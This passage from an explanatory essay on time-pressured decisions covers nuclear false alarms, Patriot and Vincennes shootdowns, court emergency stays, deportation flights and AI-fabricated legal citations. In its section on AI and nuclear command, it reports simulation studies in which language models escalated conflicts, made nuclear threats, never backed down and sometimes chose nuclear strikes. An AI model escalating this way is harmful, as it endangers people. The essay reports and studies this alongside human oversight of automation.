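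In Gates's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, William Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. that night to report 250 missiles. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, then phoned again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time and said that other warning systems had detected no launches. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to June 1980, so the month is uncertain.

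Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software that simulated a Soviet attack was already on the computers for a test and somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact fault, which might have been a human error, a computer error or both. All three command centres displayed the same false data, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack, and the satellites and radars provided the independent check.

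A different fault occurred on 3 June 1980. At 2:26 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, gives the second figure as 200. Within two minutes bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Strategic Air Command gave such orders even when it knew the data were doubtful, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape an attack.

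Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts saw different totals. The alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and three days later the system produced false missile warnings again. A software fix had failed to catch the error, so crews started their engines a second time.

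Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent circuit in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages over these lines in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages, so they did not understand why Strategic Air Command was telephoning about missiles.

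Engineers gave the test message a different format and installed a screen that showed NORAD its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's version before alerting crews. The Joint Chiefs also issued procedures for confirming such warnings before commanders moved any forces, according to a military history in the National Security Archive's collection. Starting the engines was easy and reversible, so the extra check prevented some needless alerts but left the bombers slightly less time to escape.

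The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* attributes the error to sunlight glinting off cloud tops.

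Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he broke his instructions by not reporting the missiles to his superiors, while Smithsonian Magazine says he reported a false alarm. He told the BBC that if he had sent the warning up the chain, "nobody would have said a word against it". His superiors might also have dismissed the warning, but they would have had fewer minutes left and would have heard it from an officer who was treating it as real.

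### How reassuring is the record?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had judged correctly when the machines failed. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses their findings to dispute the claim that such alarms nearly started a war. Their conclusion is fair for June 1980, when officers doubted the data almost at once.

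The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, was less impressed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that low tension with Moscow in November 1979 made people sceptical of the warning from the start. Sagan thought officers might have launched the bombers if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the computer fault, or if relations had been worse. He also thought defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

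False alarms also affect how people treat the next warning. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real warning to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether officers who were so good at spotting bad data could have recognised a real attack that began while they were looking for a fault.

### Launch on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Missiles in silos have fixed positions that an enemy can target, so a president who waits may lose them. In 1970 Harold Brown argued that the possibility of a launch on warning would make an attack on the Minuteman missile fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. An enemy gains little by destroying empty silos. Later, as Carter's defence secretary, Brown supported adding a version of the option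 to the nuclear war plan.

William Odom, the aide who would have to wake national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski if a warning came, wanted to cancel the option of launching American missiles on warning of a Soviet attack. In the autumn of 1979 he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missile fields were under attack. The American missiles would also hit Soviet silos that had already fired, and their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later. Another critic in the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes but thought that policy should not require such a fast decision.

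McNamara had taken a stronger line in the early 1960s. According to a witness, he told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. Missile submarines later offered a cheaper way to ensure that enough missiles survived, since an enemy cannot destroy them all without knowing where they are.

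Fisher's two conditions for waiting, new information and the freedom to choose afterwards, help separate the two positions. A few more minutes bring more radar data and, if the attack is real, eventually proof from the explosions. Those explosions may destroy missiles in silos before they can be used, but missiles on submarines can still be fired. A country therefore has less reason to fire early the more it relies on weapons that can survive an attack.

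Defenders of launch on warning can argue that war planners wanted to hit certain targets, such as enemy missile bases and command centres, as fast as possible, though Odom's point about empty silos weakens this argument for the missile bases. A better argument is that the threat may deter an attack even if no president would carry it out. President Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning took this position. Under it, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an irrevocable way, but would leave Soviet planners very unsure what it would do.

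To keep an enemy guessing, however, the United States has to keep its missiles ready to fire, so a false alarm could reach a president who has the option to launch them and only a few minutes to decide. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that putting this option into war plans had also weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was under way. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama both criticised the posture, but neither changed it as president. The National Security Archive interprets remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 as a strong sign that Russia follows a similar policy.

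The Soviet Union also prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, which allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to start a retaliatory launch if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear explosions had occurred. Blair was uneasy that it left so much to so few people and to automation. But a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, so delegating the final launch could in principle give leaders more time to decide. This works only if Perimeter never mistakes something else for an attack.

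The safeguards stopped every known false alarm, but the record mostly shows how well duty officers filter warnings. It gives little evidence of how a president would choose with four minutes left, because by 1980 none had joined the conference at which they would have been asked for a decision.

### Seconds: the Patriot batteries of 2003

Air defence crews have even less time. A presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives a total flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven minutes for another, and a crew can act only after its radar has found the missile. For this reason, the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

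During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did damage. The crews also shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success and examined the two shootdowns.

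It found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and that a battery on the battlefield could receive little information from other radars. The Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles.

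Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. But there were so few real targets that the mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, where its rules could not handle ambiguous cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave operators less training and used less experienced crews. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

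The second shootdown happened even though commanders had already tried to slow the system down. After the Tornado, they put the launchers on standby, so that the Patriot could track targets automatically but not fire until someone had taken another look. Then radar interference produced a false missile on the screen. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

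The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission. This prevented further mistakes but left troops with little protection, because approval could take longer than a missile's flight. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing urged crews to operate the system manually.

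### The Vincennes, 1988

People also make mistakes when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the seven minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the order to fire.

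The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. An operator picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and labelled the airliner an F-14. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. One of his officers recommended engaging at 20 miles. Rogers waited, and once the aircraft was within ten miles he had less than a minute to decide.

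In that last stretch, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily. The officer in charge of air defence passed the reports on to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him, which displayed the correct altitude. Military doctors called the petty officer's error "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes the lead investigator's phrase, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data".

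Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal and sent the air defence officer a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the altitude would probably not have settled the matter and had the letter withdrawn. Both considered Rogers's decision reasonable, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. They were judging their own service, and they had no flight recorder or other evidence from Iran. But Crowe also faulted the large screens in front of the captain, which could not show altitude, and recommended that they at least show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

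### When a person on the loop is a real check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. The term fits the Patriot crews of 2003 but not the crew of the Vincennes, who believed each other over accurate equipment. A rule to trust the machine less would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

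Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something goes wrong, operators have to work out what is happening before they can act. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official policy on human control.

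The warning officers of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov in 1983 show that the arrangement can work. They had several minutes, evidence that did not come through the faulty equipment, and an idea of what a real attack would look like. Nothing would fire if they did nothing. The Patriot crews lacked most of these advantages. They had little outside information and had learned to trust the software, and in automatic mode the system fired unless they intervened. The Vincennes crew had the evidence on a screen, but the officer responsible for checking the reports did not look at it.

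A person supervising an automated system is therefore a real check on it only if they have time to look, a separate source to consult, and enough practice with unusual cases to recognise what is suspicious. The organisation also has to accept that its people will sometimes wrongly stop the machine. The Army has since taught Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found in 2017 that training was still too short and that the same kinds of error recurred in tests.

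The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, and Hawley accepts that this has limits. If dozens of missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving each shot will be too slow. Crews therefore need to know when to hand control to the automated system and when to take it back, which is harder to teach than either manual or automatic operation alone.

### AI, targeting and nuclear command

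Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons as AI spreads. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France joined it in a similar statement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these promises is a treaty, and outsiders have no way to verify them.

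Their wording matters because the Cold War alarms arose well before anyone had to decide whether to launch. An AI system that sorts satellite data could give a president a false picture even if a human still gave every order. The American commitment covers the information as well as the decision, while the Biden-Xi statement mentions only the decision.

Human approval can also become a formality in conventional war. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, a person reviewed every target but, like the Patriot crews, had no time to look at separate evidence.

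*The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 essay from United Nations University by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, focuses more on the danger of machines reacting to each other. One country's AI might estimate a 70 per cent chance of aggression and recommend a defensive alert. The other country's AI would classify the alert as preparation for an attack, which would seem to confirm the first forecast. Marwala fears "flash wars", in which interacting programs escalate a conflict the way trading software amplified the stock market crash of 2010. He proposes "deliberate friction", including limits on how fast models can update without human oversight, auditable records, and human approval at key points.

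The essay is a warning and gives no example of such a war. The Patriot's history also shows that friction is hard to add. Putting the launchers on standby added friction, but it failed because one commander did not know, or forgot, what "ready" would do. Requiring the Air Force's permission also added friction, but it would have stopped crews from answering a real missile in time. Friction does the least harm where an attack cannot destroy the means of response, and in decisions such as raising an alert, which can usually wait for a telephone call.

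Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases chose nuclear strikes. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of simulated nuclear crises between newer models, which readily made nuclear threats and never chose to back down, though they sometimes reduced the violence. These results are a reason to doubt that a model's advice in a crisis would be more cautious than an officer's. They do not predict what a military system would do, because nothing is at stake in a game and a model's behaviour depends on its instructions and the moves the designer allows.

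## Courts: emergency orders and temporary stays

A federal lawsuit in the United States often takes years. A judge hears the evidence and rules, and then a court of appeals and sometimes the Supreme Court review the ruling. If the defendant can demolish the building or deport the plaintiff in the meantime, winning the case may be worth very little. Judges can therefore issue several kinds of temporary orders that control what happens while a case is pending.

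### Four ways to hold a situation still

| Order | Effect | What the applicant must show | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Forbids a party to act, if necessary before the judge hears that party | In practice, much the same as for a preliminary injunction, plus immediate danger if the other side gets no hearing | 14 days, renewable once |
| Preliminary injunction | Forbids a party to act, after both sides have argued | Likely victory, likely irreparable harm, a favourable balance of hardships, and the public interest | Until the final judgment, often a year or more |
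| Stay pending appeal | Suspends a lower court's ruling | A strong case on appeal, irreparable harm, no substantial injury to others, and the public interest | Until the appeal ends |
| Administrative stay | Suspends a ruling while judges consider a stay pending appeal | No settled test | Days in theory, sometimes months |

*Irreparable harm* is harm that a later payment cannot compensate for. When the Supreme Court decides whether to grant a stay itself, it also considers whether four justices would probably agree to hear the case and whether a majority might well reverse the ruling.

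A judge who issues any of these orders is guessing who will win, and has to compare two possible mistakes. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner reduced the comparison to a formula. The judge should grant an injunction if

p × A > (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance that the plaintiff will win, A the irreparable harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and B the irreparable harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. Suppose that p is 0.4, A is 100 and B is 10. The two sides come to 40 and 6, so the judge should grant it. But a judge who follows the usual test strictly would refuse, because a plaintiff with a 40 per cent chance is not likely to win. Courts of appeals disagree about how far great harm can make up for a weaker case. Nobody can put real numbers on A and B either, so the formula helps mainly by reminding judges that an unlikely mistake may be the expensive one.

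### When a pause becomes the decision

The administrative stay began as a way to give judges time to read the papers. Bayefsky (2022), in *Administrative Stays*, found that federal courts had no common standard for granting one. She notes that the stay lasts until the judges decide the next motion, and that they may take longer to decide once a stay is in place. In spring 2020 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit used two such stays to let Texas enforce its pandemic limits on abortion for a total of 19 days. The court exempted women who would otherwise pass the legal limit for an abortion while they waited. Another court's administrative stay of an order about homelessness in Los Angeles lasted over four months.

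A temporary stay can last longer than the event it affects. The House of Representatives wanted Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, to testify for its impeachment of President Donald Trump. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's Texas Order Highlights Abuse of Dubious Shortcut*, an administrative stay kept the House from getting his testimony in time.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in March 2024 over S.B. 4, a Texas law that let state judges order migrants to return to Mexico. A federal judge blocked the law on 29 February, and on 2 March the Fifth Circuit suspended that ruling with a one-sentence administrative stay. Justice Samuel Alito (2024), in *United States v. Texas*, then put an administrative stay on the Fifth Circuit's stay, which kept the law blocked until 13 March. He extended his stay to 18 March, and on that day extended it again without an end date. On 19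 March the full Court lifted it, and Texas could enforce the law.

In a concurring opinion in *United States v. Texas* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why she would not interfere with the Fifth Circuit so early. An administrative stay gives judges time to assess an appeal's chances. She acknowledged that the choice is not neutral, since it rests on a quick judgement about which mistake would do more harm. She also worried that a court might use an administrative stay to avoid applying the full test for a stay pending appeal. In her view, judges should keep such a stay in place only for as long as they need to decide sensibly about the longer one, and if it drags on, the Supreme Court may have to treat it as a stay pending appeal.

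Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that point had already come. In her dissent she listed five recent administrative stays in the Fifth Circuit that had lasted between 41 and 85 days. She argued that every such stay should have a time limit and preserve the status quo, and that this one did neither. Barrett replied that nobody has settled what the status quo is. In this case it could be the situation on the day before Texas passed the law, the day before the lawsuit or the day the appeal arrived.

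A time limit is easier to apply, but a judge can extend it by signing another order, as Alito's three orders show. Barrett's warning worked faster, and the Fifth Circuit hurriedly scheduled a hearing and cancelled its own stay. The law was blocked again by 10:44 that night, according to Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University who follows the Court's emergency rulings. Bayefsky proposes that judges set a tight schedule for the main motion in the same order that grants the stay. They would leave the merits aside and ask how much each side could still gain from winning later if it lost now. By that test, a woman near the legal limit for an abortion has a stronger claim than a city that must change its policy a month sooner.

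### 15 March 2025, hour by hour

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed the events that followed.

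| Time, Saturday 15 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five Venezuelans held in Texas sue in Washington to stop their removal |
| About 8 a.m. | Boasberg learns that the case is his |
| 9:40 a.m. | He forbids the government to remove the five for 14 days, without hearing from it |
| 10:15 a.m. | Their lawyers ask for an order covering everyone in the same position, and the government asks to wait until Monday |
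| Just after 11 a.m. | Boasberg schedules a hearing for 5 p.m. |
| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes Trump's proclamation |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns until 6 so that the government's lawyer can find out whether planes are leaving |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes take off from Harlingen, Texas |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg extends the order to the whole group and says anyone in the air must come back |
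| 7:25 p.m. | He posts the written order |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras |
| After midnight | They land in El Salvador, where most passengers go to a prison for terrorists |

The lawyers sued 16 hours before the first plane left. Nearly seven of those hours passed before the judge knew about the case, and almost six more passed between the scheduling of the hearing and its start. Because of the morning order, guards took several of the five plaintiffs off the planes, so a court order could reach an airfield quickly when officials passed it on.

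Boasberg could have extended the morning order to everyone at 11 a.m. and held the hearing afterwards. A day's delay would have done the government little harm, and its lawyer had almost no information to offer at the hearing. But at 11 the proclamation was still unpublished, and the judge would have been stopping an unannounced programme on behalf of people who had not yet sued. The government also had not told him whether it would pause removals until the hearing.

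The planes left during the 38 minutes that Boasberg had set aside to find out whether they were leaving. Bank regulators face a similar problem when depositors hear that officials are meeting about their bank and can withdraw their money before a decision is made. But here the government, which could act first, was also a party to the case, and Boasberg concluded that it had apparently tried to act before he could rule. The government denies breaking the order. It says the planes had left American airspace before he gave his oral order, and that the written order forbade "removing" people without mentioning planes already in the air.

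The planes stood in Honduras for several hours after both versions of the order were issued. People could be brought back. One Venezuelan woman swore that she and seven other women were flown back after El Salvador refused to accept them. The men stayed in prison for four months, until a prisoner exchange in July.

### Obeying an order that was wrong

On 7 April, ten days after the government applied, the Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's orders by five votes to four. The majority held that the detainees should have gone to court in Texas, where the government was holding them, and filed for *habeas corpus*, a petition asking a judge whether a detention is lawful. But all nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the Act must get notice in time to go to court.

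Boasberg nevertheless found on 16 April that there was probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt. He wrote that an order binds the parties until a court reverses it, even if it later proves mistaken. Without that rule, emergency orders would be almost useless, because judges issue them before they can be sure of the law, and anyone who expected to win on appeal could ignore them.

The contempt case has moved slowly. A panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above Boasberg, threw out his finding in August. In November the full court refused by eight votes to three to revive it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025). Several judges wrote, however, that he could resume his inquiry. He did, and on 12 December the appeals court froze the inquiry with an administrative stay. In April 2026 a divided panel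 ordered him to end it. Associated Press' *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation of deportation flights* (2026) reports that the majority called the inquiry "intrusive" and an abuse of his discretion.

In June the full D.C. Circuit (2026) cancelled that ruling, agreed to hear the case again and left the December stay in force. At a three-hour hearing on 29 September, a government lawyer argued that only a prosecutor may investigate a crime. Many of the judges sounded sceptical, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026). They had not ruled by 5 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Boasberg's Trump Contempt Probe Returns* (2026). By then the inquiry had been paused for almost ten months, mostly under a stay meant to give judges a few days to consider the matter.

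### One o'clock in the morning

Five weeks after the flights, officials at a detention centre in northern Texas gave Venezuelans notices saying they would be removed under the Alien Enemies Act. At 12:34 a.m. on Friday 18 April, lawyers in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* asked a federal judge there to stop the removals. Shortly after midday they asked again for a quick ruling, and at 3:02 p.m., still without an answer, they appealed. The Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal because the lawyers had given the judge only 42 minutes to respond to the second request.

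They had also gone to the Supreme Court. Around 1 a.m. on Saturday, the justices ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group until further notice. Justices Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented, and Alito objected that the Court had acted in the middle of the night, without hearing from the government or explaining its order.

The Court explained its order on 16 May, by seven votes to two. It held that 14 hours and 28 minutes without a ruling, counted from the first request, amounted to refusing an injunction when removal was imminent. It said about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, "surely does not pass muster". The government had also told the courts that it could not bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had sent to El Salvador by mistake, so a wrong removal might be permanent. The Court kept the ban in place but did not decide whether Trump could lawfully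 use the Act, and sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit.

Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit defended the trial judge and objected that the justices, by counting from 12:34 a.m., seemed to expect trial courts to work through the night. "We seem to have forgotten that this is a district court—not a Denny's," he wrote, referring to a diner chain that stays open all night. His complaint has some force, since the trial judge had been working on the motion and wanted to hear the government's side. But the government chose the 24-hour window, and a court that keeps its normal pace in such a case lets one party decide how much of a hearing the other gets.

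The midnight order was also better designed than Boasberg's. It came before anyone had left and told officials to do nothing, which left little room to argue about what counted as obeying.

### The Supreme Court's emergency docket

Requests like these go to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, which critics call the *shadow docket*. The justices normally rule on written arguments, without a hearing. Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, counted 136 applications between October 2024 and October 2025. The Court granted none of the 49 requests to stop or permit executions or the 32 repeat requests. The other 55 applications asked it to intervene in cases such as those above, and it set six of those for a hearing.

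The Court granted 26 of the remaining 49 requests, or 53 per cent, compared with 23 per cent the term before. Half of the decisions took 22 days or less. The average was 36 days, partly because eight linked requests about one environmental rule took almost three months. Written opinions accompanied 31 per cent of decisions, up from almost none between 2015 and 2017. Majority opinions averaged 732 words and dissents 2,731.

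These figures can understate how quickly the Court acts. Davis lists *A.A.R.P.* as taking 28 days, the time to the May ruling, but the Court took only a few hours to issue the order that kept the detainees in Texas.

The Trump administration filed 27 of the 55 emergency requests and won 19 of its 21 that had a clear outcome. ProPublica, using its own definitions, counted 63 emergency rulings and 56 signed decisions in argued cases, the first time in at least two decades that emergency rulings outnumbered signed decisions. The justices disclosed only 17 per cent of their votes on emergency requests.

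Vladeck told ProPublica that the pattern shows "a court going out of its way to enable Trump" and damages its credibility. He also objects to the administrative stays that single justices issue before the full Court rules, noting that three were in force at once in September 2025. One kept Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, out of office after lower courts had found her dismissal unlawful. Another let Trump withhold foreign aid that Congress had approved, through a "pocket rescission", a request to cancel spending made so late in the financial year that the money lapses before Congress responds. On 26 September the full Court sided with the administration in a temporary order, but the money was due to lapse four days later, leaving nothing to spend.

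Unexplained orders are also hard for lower courts to follow, because judges need to know the reason for a ruling to apply it to other cases. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow its emergency rulings in similar cases, and Justice Neil Gorsuch rebuked judges for failing to do so.

Some justices defend the practice. NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge* reports that Barrett and Justice Brett Kavanaugh have warned that writing a preliminary opinion may create a "lock-in effect" by committing the Court before it has heard the full case. Alito points out that the parties, not the justices, file the applications. Kavanaugh has also argued that someone must decide whether a major policy is in effect during years of litigation, and that refusing to intervene is itself a decision because it leaves the lower court's order in force.

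Some scholars fault trial judges for their use of administrative stays. Moore (2025), in *So Called Administrative Stays in Trump 2.0*, calls it "novel and extraordinary" for them to halt executive action this way. Several did so early in 2025, temporarily blocking a freeze on federal spending and the dismissal of officials. Such an order can stop a government policy before any judge has assessed whether it is likely to be illegal.

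Kavanaugh is right that the Court cannot stay out of these disputes, but this does not explain why it so often gives no reasons. It could name the deciding factor in one paragraph, such as the balance of harm or that the case was filed in the wrong court, without committing itself to much. The lock-in argument is stronger against long opinions on the merits. The administration's 90 per cent success rate does not prove bias by itself, since its lawyers chose which of their many defeats to take to the Court. The rate is also high because the justices have repeatedly accepted that a government suffers irreparable harm whenever a judge wrongly stops it from carrying out a policy, which makes that part of the test easy to meet.

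### Nationwide pauses after Trump v. CASA

Until 2025, one trial judge could suspend a federal policy for the whole country. Three judges each suspended Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In March, the government asked the Supreme Court to narrow their injunctions, and the Court, unusually, held a hearing in May.

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided 6–3 on 27 June 2025, Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that Congress had probably never given federal courts the power to issue *universal injunctions*, which block a policy for everyone. A judge may block a policy only as far as needed to fully protect the people who sue. The justices did not rule on whether the birthright citizenship order was lawful, and they said it could not take effect for 30 days.

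In *CASA* the justices left open other ways to pause a policy broadly. Judges can still protect a *class*, a group of people who have the same claim and are represented by a few of their members. On 10 July a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them. Boasberg had also provisionally certified a class at his Saturday hearing, and in *A.A.R.P.* the justices protected a class that no judge had yet certified. *CASA* also did not settle whether the law on administrative procedure lets judges cancel an agency's regulation for everyone.

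Setting up a class takes more work than getting a universal injunction, because the plaintiffs must show that their claims are alike enough to decide together. If they cannot, the people affected have to sue one by one. *CASA* reduces the chance that a single judge's mistake halts a lawful policy across the country, but it lets the government keep enforcing an unlawful one against anyone who has not yet reached a court.

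### More filings than anyone can check

Even without a midnight deadline, courts can fall behind when cases arrive faster than judges can decide them. From mid-2025 the government denied bond hearings to many detained immigrants, and thousands filed habeas petitions, each in the district where the petitioner was held. In January 2026 the chief federal judge in Minnesota, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 court orders in 74 cases that he said the immigration authorities had violated. Judges have less time for new petitions when they must also enforce earlier orders.

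AI also adds to the work, because it makes documents faster to write but no faster to check. If a chatbot drafts a brief with 20 citations in a few minutes, and a law clerk needs six minutes to confirm each one, checking the brief takes two hours. Fifty such briefs a month would take up more than half of the clerk's working time. Clerks have always had to check citations, but before AI they could usually assume that the cases existed.

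In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court had to find the errors itself because his opponents had not noticed them. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of such rulings from around the world, had recorded more than 500 by the end of 2025, many involving people without lawyers. The database covers only mistakes that a court caught and wrote about, so it does not show how many filings AI helped to draft or whether people now sue more often. Some people who use AI for their filings would otherwise have had no help.

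Judges' staff have introduced AI errors into rulings, including an emergency order. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order against a state law banning diversity programmes in schools. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate later told the Senate that a clerk had drafted it with the AI tool Perplexity and that it had gone out before the usual review. Also in July, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision after an intern had used ChatGPT.

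Most courts have relied on existing duties. The Fifth Circuit proposed in 2023 that lawyers certify whether they had used AI and checked the results, but dropped the proposal in 2024, though some individual judges require such a certificate. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings or referral to the police. In July 2025, the office that administers the American federal courts issued interim guidance advising judges and their staff to verify anything AI produces and not to delegate decisions to it.

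Courts can penalize a filer for citing a nonexistent case only after someone has spent time finding the error. Requiring filers to attach a copy of every case they cite would move the checking back to them, since nobody can attach a decision that does not exist. It would also slow down an honest applicant who has 24 hours to stop a plane, so courts would need to let that applicant send the copies later.

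## Company boards: Trans Union, the poison pill and OpenAI in 2023

Unlike a judge, who can order both sides to wait a few days, company directors cannot make a bidder extend an offer that expires on Sunday evening. But they can decide as fast as they like, since they do not have to publish a proposal or hear objections first. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board directs a company's business under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. Delaware courts mostly examine how directors reached a decision, not whether it was wise.

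The directors' main protection is the *business judgment rule*, a presumption that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues must disprove at least one of these. Before they decide, the *duty of care* requires directors to learn the important facts that are reasonably available. To prove a breach, a shareholder must show *gross negligence*, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The law sets no minimum time, so directors may decide in an hour if they already know what they need to know.

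### Two hours to sell Trans Union

Trans Union leased railway cars and had more tax credits than it could use. In July 1980 its managers gave the board a five-year forecast, in which they concluded that the company had "sufficient time to fully develop our course of action". The options they listed did not include selling the company.

By September Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, was nearly 65, the company's retirement age, and was looking for a buyer. His finance chief, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated that managers could easily buy the company with borrowed money at $50 a share, but that $60 would be very difficult. Van Gorkom settled on $55. On Saturday 13 September, without consulting his board, he proposed that price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially.

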